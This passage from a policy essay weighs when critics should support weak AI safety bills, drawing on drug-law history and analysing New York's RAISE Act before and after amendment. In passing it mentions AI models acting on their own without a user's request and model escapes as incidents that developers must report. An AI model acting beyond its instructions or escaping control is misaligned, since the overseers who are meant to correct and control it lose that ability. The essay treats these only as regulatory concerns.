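The weak law did help, because by 1937 it had created an agency with inspectors who could find the bottles and officials who knew what powers they lacked. But it took 56 years and two disasters to move from regulating labels to requiring proof that drugs were safe and effective, and a comparable disaster with AI might kill far more people or be impossible to reverse. People also remember drug law because it ended well. By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left tens of thousands of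 existing chemicals on the market without requiring tests, and Congress did not substantially strengthen it for 40 years.

The experiments and the history suggest looking at whether a weak law puts in place people and powers that a later law can use, and whether its promoters are honest about how little it does. They give no general rule about whether weak laws help or hinder strong ones.

### Four positions a critic can take

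A critic should support even a weak bill if it would lower catastrophic risk compared with what is likely to happen otherwise, it does not remove protections worth more than those it adds, and its promoters describe it accurately. Even someone who wants a ban can take this position, as Dickens does, unless there is evidence that this particular bill would make a ban less likely.

If the bill meets the same conditions except that people are likely to overestimate what it does, the critic should support it while naming its limits. The carbon tax experiments are the best argument for this position, since participants who learned how little the nudge would do still supported the nudge. The critic should name the limits publicly and specifically, for example by saying that the bill gives no official the power to stop a dangerous model. Voters can't act on a general remark that "more work remains."

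If one or two clauses in a bill do more harm than its useful safeguards do good, and the sponsors can still change those clauses, it makes sense to oppose the bill unless they do. Charlie Bullock took roughly this position on the June 2026 federal draft, and the sponsors have since said that they will let stronger state laws stand. But critics who would rather have the unamended bill than nothing should support it while asking for the amendment, because if they bluff and the sponsors refuse to amend it, they may prevent a useful law from passing.

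It is right to oppose a bill outright when no realistic amendment would help, usually because the harmful clause is the bill's purpose. This was true of the ten-year ban on state AI laws and of SB 3444, which would have contained little without its liability shield. A bill that takes nothing away but requires only a statement of good intentions also deserves opposition if voters would believe it works and its sponsors refuse to add anything. If nobody would believe it works, critics can spend their time on something else.

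All four depend on a forecast of what happens if the bill fails, so a critic whose forecast changes can honestly move from one to another even if the bill's text stays the same.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act has existed in two quite different versions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers that had spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and implement "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. A disaster was defined as an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage. Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of a greater risk of disaster.

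New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes in the next session. Hochul signed RAISE on those terms in December 2025, and the legislature amended it early in 2026. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As signed and amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
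| Safety standard | Appropriate safeguards, and no release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk | The developer's own published framework |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who oversees it | The Attorney General | The Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

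The June version deserved clear support. No American law addressed catastrophic AI risk at the time, SB 53 was still in draft, and the bill removed nothing that anyone already had. Its weaknesses were that courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, perhaps after a disaster, and that the Attorney General had few staff who could judge a developer's safeguards. But a developer could not have satisfied it just by writing a document and following it, and its incident clause would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

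In December 2025, it was harder to decide whether to support the changes. They made the bill clearly worse than the June text, but the amended law was still better than no law in New York if Hochul would otherwise have vetoed the bill. A veto was plausible, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before and President Trump signed his order against state AI laws that same December. Critics should have accepted the changes if they thought Hochul would veto the bill and opposed them otherwise, but outsiders had little way of knowing what she would do.

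Now that New York's law exists, the best position is to support it while naming its limits. California already requires the same large developers to publish frameworks, so New York's law adds little on paper except a 72-hour reporting deadline, where California allows 15 days; somewhat higher fines for repeat violations; and a backup if a court or a later legislature weakens SB 53. The new office may matter more than any of these. It sits in a department experienced in supervising banks and insurers, will register the large developers, and can issue regulations, so it is the kind of lasting institution that Dickens hopes weak laws will create.

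The limits worth naming in New York's law are mostly those of SB 53. The developer writes its own standard, and no official can hold back a model because its safeguards are poor. The definition of an incident probably has the same gap, in which case the shorter reporting deadline will not apply to model escapes that hurt nobody. Hochul's office called the law "nation-leading". That was fair as a comparison with other states, but a voter could easily take it to mean that New York had dealt with the danger.

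Alex Bores, who wrote the act, has not encouraged that belief and has called for more than the act provides. If New York's legislators widen the definition of an incident and restore some version of the duty to safeguard, the amended law will have been a useful first step. If they cite the law as a reason to do neither, critics should stop defending it as a first step and campaign to replace it.
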